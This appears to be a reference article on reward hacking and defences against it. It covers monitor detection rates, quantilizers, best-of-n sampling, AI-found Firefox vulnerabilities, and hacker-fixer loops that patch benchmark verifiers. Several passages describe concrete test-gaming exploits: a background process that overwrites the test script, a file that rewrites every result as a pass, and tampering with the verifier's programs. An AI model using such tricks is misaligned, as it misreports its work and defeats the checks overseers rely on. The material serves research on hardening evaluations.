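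The designer of a metric usually controls the computer and can record every command, but she also has to recognise a hack in the record. In the earlier test by Bercovich and colleagues, a monitor that saw only commands and results caught 44% of hacks at a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs. If its results were independent from run to run, it would have a 94% chance of catching an agent at least once in five hacks, and a 23% chance of flagging an honest agent at least once in five runs. However, five uses of the same trick look much alike, so a monitor that misses the first will probably miss the others.

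Shared weaknesses limit every layered defence. Suppose a hack has to get past four checks, and each check misses one hack in ten. If the misses are independent, one hack in 10,000 gets through. Suppose instead that each check still misses one in ten, but one hack in 100 gets past all four, perhaps because they all read a log that the agent can edit. Slightly more than one hack in 100 then gets through, about 100 times as many as before, and a fifth check that reads the same log would hardly help. About 99% of the successful hacks use the shared weakness, so training on the results would reinforce those hacks.

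A recent experiment with simulated robots shows this happening. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A simulator predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress on the task, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers then added errors to the simulator's predictions, such as random noise of about 10 centimetres in the positions of objects.

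Khattar and colleagues also tried a safety filter that discarded every sequence the simulator predicted to be unsafe before choosing the one with the most progress. With noisy positions, the filter let an unsafe sequence through in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. The filter and the score used the same faulty predictions, so a larger search found more sequences that were wrongly predicted to be both safe and effective. Part of the increase may have occurred because they excluded decisions in which the filter rejected every candidate. Such rejections must have been more common with five candidates than with 75.

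Android's one Rust memory vulnerability shows how layers of defence can help when they don't share a weakness. The error was in the image library CrabbyAVIF, in unsafe code that the compiler relies on the programmer to get right. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, doesn't depend on the source code being correct. It surrounds large blocks with forbidden zones. The overflow would have hit one of those zones and crashed the program, so an attacker could not have used it. Vander Stoep still doesn't think layers are enough. When a program has many flaws, attackers can chain them together to get past the layers, and Google found that layered protections slowed its software and its developers while giving too little assurance.

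### Loopholes that can be undone

Premise 4 is false for loopholes whose harm is small or can be undone, because finding them late is good enough. A forged xrandr on a disposable test machine is harmless if nobody trains a model on the result or uses it to compare models. If a designer finds a hack spreading during training and has kept a copy of the model from before it appeared, she can go back to that copy and lose only some computing time.

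Some harm builds up gradually. If a system does the same amount of damage every day and has a 10% chance of getting caught each day, the designer should expect about ten days' damage. Better monitoring that raises the chance to 50% reduces this to two days.

Monitoring of this kind can't stop an action that does all its damage at once, such as sending a secret key to an outside server or deleting the only copy of a database. Premise 4 is true in these cases, and only defences that act beforehand help, such as requiring a person's approval or cutting off network access. These defences also have to be extremely reliable, because four independent checks that together let through one attempt in 10,000 would let through about ten in 100,000.

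### Limits on the goal

The designer can also reduce what an optimizer gains from a loophole. On KernelBench the score had no upper limit, so an agent could get an enormous reported speedup by slowing down the reference program. If the designer caps the score at a speedup of three, an agent that can honestly reach three gains nothing by cheating, but an agent that can't still has a reason to cheat. The cap also denies extra credit to a program that really is ten times faster.

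Some people who are less worried about advanced AI extend this idea to whole tasks. Suppose a company asks a system to deliver 1,000 parcels by Friday for less than £5,000. A scheme that takes years to prepare misses the deadline, and one that requires huge resources exceeds the budget. Each limit may have loopholes, but a harmful scheme has to get round every limit at once. The limits only have to make every harmful scheme harder than delivering the parcels, not impossible. On this view, Yudkowsky's series of patches might come to an end, because each patch raises the ability needed for the next bad plan and no real system has unlimited ability.

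One reply is that a system with a capped goal may still go too far in making sure it reaches that goal. A system that maximises its chance of delivering the 1,000 parcels might take drastic measures to raise that chance from 99% to 99.9%. The company could tell it to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance, but a drastic plan could still qualify, and the rule wouldn't favour an ordinary plan over it. Another reply is that somebody has to enforce the limits. If the deadline depends on a clock that the system can reset, the deadline is one more metric with a loophole. Tight limits also rule out much of what people want from capable systems. Making a system consider only the next minute limits the damage it can do over ten years, but also prevents it from running a ten-year research programme.

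These replies show that limits aren't sufficient for a very capable system on a long task, but limits are still useful. Many tasks are short, and a budget and a deadline reduce the worst damage a loophole can do, even if the designer has never found it.

A related proposal is to give an AI diminishing marginal utility, so each further gain is worth less to it than the last. The AI would then have little reason to risk a secure modest gain for a small chance of an enormous one. A supporter of the proposal compared it with an older idea, the quantilizer, in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

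### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper. According to MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), the idea makes precise what it means to look for a good plan instead of the best one.

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, written γ, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving. For example, γ(a) could be the probability that a person doing the job would take action a. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well it expects them to score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, with the same relative probabilities as in γ. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches an optimizer that always takes the action it expects to score best among those with nonzero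 probability under γ.

Because the quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability, it can make any remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Let Q(a) be its probability of choosing a, and let c(a) be the harm that a does, which is never negative and which the designer need not know. Then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, so Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

Sampling from the top fraction q of ordinary actions, ranked by score, causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. Sampling from the top 10% multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100. The designer doesn't have to list the harmful actions or be able to recognise them. Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee gets a higher expected score.

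*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who takes an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one, but someone who takes the highest-scoring apple will get the rotten one if it happens to score highest.

To see what we give up for the guarantee, suppose the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the actions do an average of 1 point of harm that the metric doesn't measure. In the worst case, the top-scoring actions do all the harm.

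| Fraction sampled (q) | Average score | Average harm, at worst | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.05 | 97.5 | 20 | 77.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

The best guarantee, about 86, comes from sampling roughly the top 14%. Sampling a smaller fraction adds more possible harm than it adds to the score. But the designer has to know roughly how harmful ordinary behaviour is. If the average harm is 10 points instead of 1, sampling the top 10% guarantees only −5, while plain imitation guarantees 40. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which also studies quantilizing agents, leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

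The loss of performance can be much greater than in the table. If people would take a certain action once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 1% takes it at most once in 10,000. This limit applies equally to disastrous loopholes and brilliant honest solutions. A quantilizer based on ordinary human play would rarely make a move like AlphaGo's Move 37.

### Where the guarantee fails

*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. Records of people's work are an obvious source for tasks that people already do, but they are less useful for tasks that nobody has done, which are often the ones people most want help with.

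Long tasks are a further difficulty. If an agent takes ten steps and samples from the top 10% at each one, a particular sequence of steps can be up to 10 billion times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. The total harm is still at most ten times the ordinary level if each step does its own separate harm, but this limit no longer holds if the harm comes from the combination of steps. Sampling once from the top 10% of complete ten-step plans restores the limit. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to many-step problems with a finite number of situations and actions, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. However, computing a quantilizer for a fully described problem is different from training one, which the participant in the Forethought discussion called an open problem.

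The guarantee also assumes that whatever the metric leaves out is harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee can fail if the metric leaves out benefits too. Ordinary behaviour may do serious harm that equally large benefits offset, and a quantilizer could multiply the harm while losing the benefits. If the unmeasured part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

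Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control problems, each with a deliberately bad metric. In one, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, although the aim was for it to travel. In a pinball game, the player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, 380 for pinball and 3,835 for the hopping robot.

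The quantilizers did better on the true objective than the ordinary optimizers in all three problems. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of recordings also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on pinball and on the third problem, driving a car out of a valley. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, and Carey suggests that small samples and imperfect learning may have undermined it. The experiments support optimizing a bad metric weakly rather than fully, but they give little reason to prefer a quantilizer to simply copying people.

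### Searching less hard in practice

*Best-of-n* sampling, which developers already use, has a similar limit. A model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. This can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was for the model alone, so n corresponds to 1/q. The limit is useful only if the model's ordinary answers are very safe. In the robot experiment, the model broke a safety rule in 10.3% of its runs even when it proposed a single sequence of movements, and 75 times that rate is more than 100%, so a factor of 75 rules out nothing.

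Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n with an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The more answers a program chooses among, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one has an inflated score. They prove that as n grows, the true quality of the chosen answer either keeps moving in one direction or turns just once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n, which their algorithm can find. The algorithm needs examples whose true quality somebody has already measured, so it helps only where the designer can recognise good work in at least some cases.

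In the robot experiment, searching more candidates helped slightly on average, even with a faulty simulator. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of runs that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect simulator. But in one group of tasks near simulated human hands, where the simulator exaggerated the arm's response to commands, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70%.

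Khattar and colleagues then kept all 75 candidates but chose among them at random, with better scores more likely to win. Across all the tasks, with the same exaggerated response, a moderate amount of randomness raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 9.5% to 7.2%. With noisy object positions, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Too much randomness removed most of the benefit of searching, and no single setting was best for every kind of error.

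## AI help for defenders of software

In one version of Anderson's model, every flaw is equally hard to find, and a defender who speeds up along with her attacker eventually wins because she finds them all. Long before AI could help with the search, security researchers were arguing about whether real software ever runs out of flaws. In April 2026, the makers of Firefox claimed that their browser could soon run out of them.

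### Can flaws be used up?

If finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer to find, people should find fewer in a given release as it gets older. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in a May 2003 copy of ICAT, NIST's index of published vulnerabilities. He kept the programs with at least 20 entries and dated each flaw from the release of the earliest version known to have it. After he discarded the entries he couldn't date, 1,391 flaws remained.

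He first followed four releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None of the trend lines he fitted showed a statistically significant decline. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the one for 1999 clearly declined.

The discovery rate fell when Rescorla pooled all the flaws, but pooling exaggerates the fall, since a program released in 2000 could not have produced a five-year-old flaw by 2003. Even the pooled curve implies that half the flaws remain after about 2.8 years, though the paper's text gives both 2.5 and 3.5 years. On that curve, the chance that anyone will find a particular flaw within a year is about 22%, and the true figure is probably lower.

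Rescorla concluded only that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. The four releases had between 39 and 111 flaws each, which may be too few to reveal a gradual decline. He also had no measure of how hard people were searching, apart from the number of flaws they found. If they searched twice as hard while flaws became half as common, the count would stay the same.

A public database also leaves out the flaws that attackers find and keep to themselves, so it can't show how often an attacker and a defender find the same one. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) cite a RAND study which found that zero days could survive for years. That suggests rediscovery is often slow. But they warn against assuming that nobody knew about an old bug before it was published, because offensive research groups have been searching the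 same mature programs for more than two decades.

### The Firefox results

In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, reported in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that this led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that first evaluation.

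The increase from 22 to 271 reflects changes in method as well as the change of model. The 22 came from a two-week scan by Anthropic, after which Mozilla built its own system for running models on many files in parallel. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and the engineers' improved methods. The engineers had found many more flaws with Opus 4.6 before they switched to Mythos Preview.

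In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, including one that was 20 years old, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 in other ways. About a third of those 111 were found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third were found with other models, and a third were found with older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash.

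Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. It bases that rating on how the program crashes and doesn't usually check whether an attacker could use the bug. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker normally needs one flaw to take over the process and another to get out of it. This makes finding flaws more valuable to the defender, because removing half the flaws of each kind leaves a quarter of the possible pairs.

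Outside researchers had reported several sandbox escapes that all worked in the same way, and Mozilla had changed the design to block the whole class instead of repairing each one. The logs showed that the AI system tried this route many times and that the new design stopped it.

### Holley's argument

Holley agrees that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one weak point. Mozilla had never expected to eliminate attacks, and aimed to make them too expensive for most attackers. He attributes the advantage to flaws that people can find but machines can't. Fuzzing covers some code much better than the rest. Expert researchers can find what it misses by reading the source code, but there are few of them and they work slowly. A defender can't afford to have them read everything, but an attacker can have experts spend months looking for a single bug.

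If a model can find every flaw an expert can, each discovery takes little effort. Holley writes that Mozilla has seen no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and that an elite researcher could have found every bug it has seen from the model. He doubts that future models will find entirely new kinds of bugs, because people designed Firefox in modules they could reason about. He concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will at last be able to find them all.

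His point that bugs are finite is weak on its own, because Anderson's million bugs were finite too, and Anderson's defender found 1% of them a year. His argument about the gap is much stronger, because even a small untested part of a program can cancel the defender's gains from faster testing, as the earlier calculation showed. A model that reaches the code that fuzzing misses would restore most of those gains.

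The claim that the model finds everything is harder to check, because a flaw that neither people nor Mythos Preview can find will not appear in Mozilla's records. Opus 4.6 might also have looked thorough if nobody had tried a better model. If bugs follow Brady and colleagues' law, a searcher that finds every bug in one band of difficulty leaves an equal number in the next band for a better searcher to find. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not found all the bugs, and that their scans still concentrated on selected files and functions.

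Holley himself raises another risk in a footnote. As AI writes more code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the difficulty of the bugs may then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them.

### Firefox in October

If Mozilla is reducing the number of flaws left in Firefox, the same amount of searching should eventually find fewer. The releases up to the end of October 2026 don't yet show this decline. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases have included more security fixes.

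Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high-severity, according to Tamindir's Turkish news report *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. The total can't be compared directly with those published for earlier releases, because Mozilla used to group the memory bugs it found itself under a single catalogue entry and now gives each one its own.

For April, however, Mozilla also gave the number of individual bugs, which allows a rough comparison. According to Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité*, Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks since September. At 167 fixes per release, it would fix about 360 a month, somewhat below April's 423 but still about 14 times the 2025 rate. This estimate rests on a single release and, like Rescorla's comparison, ignores how hard people were searching. If Mozilla searched much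 harder in October than in April, flaws may have become considerably scarcer.

The credits for Firefox 159 hint at how much the flaws found by different teams overlap. Tamindir attributes 102 of the flaws to Mozilla's own team, 41 to OpenAI and 24 to independent researchers, so outsiders reported 39% of them, although Mozilla had been searching with AI since February. The flaws OpenAI found were all of high severity and none was a sandbox escape, while Mozilla's team found 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes. OpenAI and Mozilla's team seem to have found rather different flaws, but the list credits each flaw to only one finder, so it can't show how many they both found.

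A count of duplicates would be more useful. Suppose two independent searches each find 100 flaws. If 50 of the flaws turn up in both, each search seems to catch about half of what is there, so the program had about 200 flaws. If only one turns up in both, the program had about 10,000. Holley should expect a result like the first. Two searchers with similar models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. Mozilla's system already checks new reports against known bugs, so Mozilla may have the data for such an estimate.

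### From finding to fixing

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Holley that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. A model that finds flaws a hundred times faster may speed up the writing and delivery of patches much less.

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of removing a flaw into five parts: generating candidate reports, checking them, establishing how serious they are, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing it. Generating candidate reports has become cheap. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview in a search that covered the OpenBSD operating system and reported several dozen findings. The average cost per finding was therefore less than about $833 if there were 24 findings, or $417 if there were 48. The run that found the best-known bug cost under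 $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Pesoli and colleagues estimated that checking the 112 reports Anthropic sent Mozilla from its Opus 4.6 scan could cost between $5,600 and $56,000. They assumed that each report would take half an hour to two hours of expert time, at $100 to $250 an hour. These figures don't come from Mozilla's records, but they make it plausible that checking costs as much as searching, or more.

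Mozilla had to review about five reports for every accepted vulnerability, since only 22 of the 112 qualified. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, Mozilla described the other 90 as genuine bugs that weren't security-sensitive, rather than false alarms, and it has fixed most of them. The security reports also came with small test cases, so engineers could confirm them quickly. Mozilla's own trials with older models had produced too many false alarms to be practical. Its current system writes and runs a test for each suspected bug and drops the ones it can't reproduce, so AI has also reduced some of the work of checking.

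Repairs still took a lot of people. More than 100 contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and its engineers describe months of long days. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that executives at large technology companies told Holley they expected to reassign thousands of engineers to similar work for months. Holley also warned that many open-source maintainers lack both access to the tools and the capacity to act on the results.

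A volunteer who receives a plausible bug report may have to work through unfamiliar code, find out which versions the flaw affects, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and coordinate a release. Much of that work is necessary even if the report turns out to be wrong. Pesoli and colleagues want future accounts of AI bug-hunting to include the hours maintainers spend on review, because a count of discovered flaws doesn't measure that time.

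A limit on repairs can undo most of what the defender gains from faster searching. With instant repair, Anderson's attacker had almost no usable flaws left once both sides were 1,000 times as productive. But suppose the defender finds nearly all of the million flaws and can repair only 100,000 of them in the year. The attacker has found about 1,000 flaws, and around 900 of those still work (by this reference's own calculation). The defender knows about almost all of those 900 but has not yet fixed them.

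In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems tried to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. In the 2025 final, the teams together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. The organisers could calculate these percentages because they knew how many flaws they had planted. Nobody can do the same for Firefox, because its total number of flaws is unknown.

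The teams patched about four in five of the flaws they found, so repair lagged only slightly behind discovery in this contest. But an attacker who knew ten of the planted flaws, picked at random, would on average have about four that still worked, and would have less than a 1% chance of having none. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, and the teams did not have to get their patches installed on anyone's computer.

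### Organisations that patch slowly

Releasing a fix tells attackers that there was a flaw. Rescorla built this into his case against routinely publishing flaws. Let p be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw anyway. Let C_priv be the harm that attackers do while only they know about it, and C_pub the harm they do after publication to users who have not installed the fix. If nobody is exploiting the flaw yet, publishing it reduces the expected harm only if

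p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose C_pub is four times C_priv. Publishing then helps only if p is above 80%. If users install fixes so promptly that C_pub falls to a quarter of C_priv, it helps whenever p is above 20%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

AI makes attackers more likely to find a flaw themselves, which strengthens the case for finding and publishing it first. But it may also help them use a published fix to attack users who haven't installed it yet, which raises C_pub. In *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Thomas reports a laboratory test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which an AI model compromised six versions of Firefox using information available when they came out. Mozilla now plans to schedule some fixes by layer of defence, so that an attacker who needs flaws in two layers is less likely to get hints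 about both at once.

A sharp rise in the number of fixes also exposes anyone who installs them late to more published flaws. At Firefox's 2025 rate, an organisation that installs each update after two months would have been exposed to about 50 published flaws at a time. At the April 2026 rate, it would be exposed to about 850, and would have to install every update within four days to get back to 50. Firefox normally updates itself, so few of its users are in this position, but companies often delay updates to other software.

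Attackers would never exploit most of those 850 flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that, by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year. VulnCheck also identified 884 vulnerabilities, of any age, for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. In 29% of them, attackers were using the flaw by the day it was published, too early for any patching policy to help. In the other 71%, organisations had at least some time to install a fix, but those that took months would often have been too late.

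The same discoveries can therefore help one defender and hurt another. Automatic updates to a well-staffed product remove flaws that attackers might have found. An organisation with old software and a slow approval process still has the flaws, and many more people now know about them. It will also benefit once it installs the updates, unless new ones keep arriving faster than it can approve them.

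### Unequal multipliers

The equal-multiplier result assumed that both sides become k times as fast at everything. In practice, k differs between stages of the work and between defenders. Mozilla's monthly fixes rose about 17-fold between 2025 and April 2026, while a volunteer project without the tools may have seen no change except more incoming reports.

Attackers also have to turn the flaws they find into working attacks. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to do this with Firefox bugs, using Opus 4.6. It got two crude attacks, which worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. In 2024 one broker was offering up to $3 million for an exclusive, working attack on the Chrome browser. Such an attack costs far more to produce than a list of bugs.

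Mozilla also had the benefit of early access to Mythos Preview. When some flaws are better hidden than others, equal improvement leaves the attacker's advantage unchanged, but a head start reduces it. Suppose the defender gets a tool six months before the attacker, and the searching that either side did beforehand is negligible by comparison. Six months after he gets it too, he has about half as many flaws that she has missed as he would have had without her head start. After five years he has only about 9% fewer. (This is again this reference's own calculation, for a program that doesn't change.)

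If all flaws are about equally hidden, the trend in discoveries would show whether attackers or defenders gain when both improve equally. Well before the attacker's advantage peaks, the defender finds flaws roughly in proportion to how much she searches. Well after the peak, even a large increase in searching turns up few new flaws. Firefox's October figures are not enough to tell which of these applies. Mozilla could find out by running the same model with the same budget on the same older code every few months, and counting only the flaws that were already there in April.

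## AI help for designers of metrics

An engineer can confirm a suspected browser flaw by making the browser crash. A designer who patches a verifier has to confirm both that the patch closes the loophole and that honest work still passes. Zhong and colleagues, whose audit found the virtual-display loopholes, also built a system in which AI agents attack a verifier, patch it and test the patch.

### The hacker-fixer loop

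Each round starts with the hacker, an agent that tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three tries, and before each retry it can read summaries of its failures. If a try succeeds, a second agent, the fixer, studies the hack and edits the verifier to block it. A third agent, the solver, then attempts the task honestly, and the patch stays only if the solver's work passes. Otherwise the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

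The loop stops when the hacker fails all three tries in a round, or after ten rounds of attack. Stopping early shows only that this particular hacker did not find another loophole in three tries.

Zhong and colleagues added two features to find more loopholes without using a better model. For the first eight rounds, the hacker can read but not change the verifier's source code. Fixers working on different tasks also share a pool of patches. When one writes a patch that could protect other tasks, it adds the patch to the pool, and the other fixers copy it into their own verifiers.

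Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the patched verifiers against stronger models that couldn't see the source code. Some attackers worked unaided, while others received a description of a known exploit, either one of 15 from public reports on KernelBench or one of eight that people had devised for Terminal Bench.

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
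|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Unaided attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Unaided attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Honest work, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result for honest work depends on a later repair, described below. All the runs and comparisons cost roughly $5,000 in model use, so this kind of help is cheap.

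The known exploits on Terminal Bench remained a bigger problem than the fall from 50% to 39% suggests, because those figures are averages over eight exploits and an optimizer needs only one that works. Before the patches, at least one of the eight worked on all 77 tasks. Afterwards, at least one still worked on 92% of the tasks, or 87% excluding passes that an AI judge considered honest.

### One verifier or many

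All KernelBench tasks share one verifier, which compiles a program, compares its output with a reference and times it. Zhong and colleagues could therefore run the loop on 100 tasks and combine the results. They measured the outcome on one task, multiplying square matrices. The final verifier for that task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

Terminal Bench tasks share little except some start-up code, so the pool was less useful. The agent also worked on the same machine that later ran the tests, and all eight known exploits took advantage of this by tampering with programs the verifier relied on. The most successful one left a process running in the background, which waited for the test script to appear and overwrote it. It worked in 87% of attempts before the patches and 73% after.

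For some tasks, no patch to the verifier can help. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The verifier runs in a container without access to the underlying disk, so it can't distinguish a secure deletion from an ordinary one. The designer would have to rebuild the test environment.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar limit with BenchJack, another system that attacks and patches benchmarks. It scored nearly perfectly on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. On SWE-bench, a nine-line file rewrote every test result as a pass. On four benchmarks, repeated patching cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of them became unhackable within three rounds. "Unhackable" can only mean that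 the attacks Wang and colleagues tried had stopped working, and they limit the claim to benchmarks without fatal design flaws.

### What source access and the pool contributed

On KernelBench, either source access or the pool was enough to block nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts at known exploits. Only 2% passed with source access alone, and 6% with the pool alone. With neither, 52% passed, and Claude Opus 4.7's unaided attacks succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before the patching. Yet the loop with neither addition had stopped after two rounds because its hacker could find no more exploits.

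On Terminal Bench, the pool without source access raised the success rate of known exploits from 52% with no defence to 56%. The rise was larger, from 43% to 51%, when Zhong and colleagues counted only the passes that their judge confirmed as hacks. Their explanation is that a hacker who couldn't read the verifier never tried to replace the programs it used, so the fixers left that weakness alone and added more shell scripts that such an attack could hijack. But the same patches cut the success rate of unaided attacks from 42% to 22%.

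More thorough patching also led verifiers to reject more honest work. In these comparisons, the original Terminal Bench verifiers accepted 79% of honest work, while the patched ones accepted 77% with only the pool, 73% with only source access and 65% with both. One task was to debug a logistic regression, a common statistical model. The fixer added checks on the calculation that stopped agents from faking the result but also rejected solvers who had legitimately changed the formula.

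### When the patches rejected everyone

The KernelBench run had a worse version of this problem. To save time, Zhong and colleagues used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver agent. That solution never calls load_inline, the standard function for adding custom code for graphics chips, although the task instructions demonstrate it. When the fixers blocked load_inline along with the exploits, the reference solution still passed. By the end, the verifier rejected all honest work from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

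In round 11, a fixer happened to test its work with load_inline, saw the failure and narrowed the patch. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest work, but only 22% of Opus's. The improvement was gone two rounds later because the fixer had copied the broader patch back from the shared pool.

To stop the verifier from rejecting honest work, Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer one honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. With two checks relaxed, the final verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest work and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked every attack. But the verifier from round 5 had been stopping most attacks by rejecting everything, so when they made the same change to it, Gemini's success rate rose from 5% to 41% with known exploits and from 0% to 61% with unaided attacks.

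### Can a weaker model hold off a stronger one?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that a weaker model can build defences that withstand a stronger attacker, and their KernelBench results support this for attackers that can't see the verifier. But those attackers also couldn't learn from failure, because Zhong and colleagues collected one set of attacks and scored it against every version of the verifier. This is a fair test of an attacker that gets no feedback, since it would submit the same programs whatever the hidden verifier contained. A model in training, by contrast, gets a score after every attempt.

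Zero successes in 49 unaided attacks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and a loophole found that often would be very common by the standards of training. The loop's own hacker, which read the source code, was still finding new exploits when the KernelBench run ended.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can patch only what its hacker discovers. They think this matters less when the hacker and the model in training are from the same generation, because both would probably find the same attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that overlapping searches favour the defender of software for the same reason. But similarity is less helpful among the models that check the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those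 of people. If the hacker, fixer and solver all come from one family of models, they may all miss the same loophole.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and gave some of the strong attackers the source code. They also moved the verifier to a separate machine that receives only specified files from the agent. The weaker models GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra did the attacking and patching in the loop. The table shows the results when Claude Opus 5 then attacked the tasks or attempted them honestly. SETA is the collection that includes the virtual display.

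| Share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that passed, before and after | Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | KernelBench (53 tasks) | SETA (155 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided attacks | 70% to 12% | 93% to 0% | 90% to 35% |
| Known exploits | 95% to 5% | 68% to 0% | 99% to 16% |
| Attacks with the source code | 99% to 63% | 98% to 81% | 99% to 74% |
| Honest work | 93% to 91% | 99% to 98% | 95% to 90% |

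On KernelBench, a verifier stopped every attack a model made unaided, but four out of five got through once the same model could read the verifier's code. The weaker defender had succeeded mainly because it had information the attacker lacked. An attacker may get that information anyway, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

Moving the verifier to a separate machine addresses a whole class of exploits at once, and on Terminal Bench it did more against known exploits than patching did. It cut Opus 5's success rate with them from 95% to 18% before the patching loop had written any patches. When Zeng and colleagues ran the whole loop without the separation, the rate was still 82%. But against an attacker with the source code, separation alone only cut the success rate from 99% to 96%, and any real progress came from patching.

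That progress slowed after the first two rounds. Opus 5's success rate with the source code fell from 96% to 77% in those two rounds, then to 73% after five rounds, 67% after ten and 63% after fifteen. It was still falling, so more rounds would probably help. Software has a similar long tail of rare bugs, where each further improvement takes more searching than the last.

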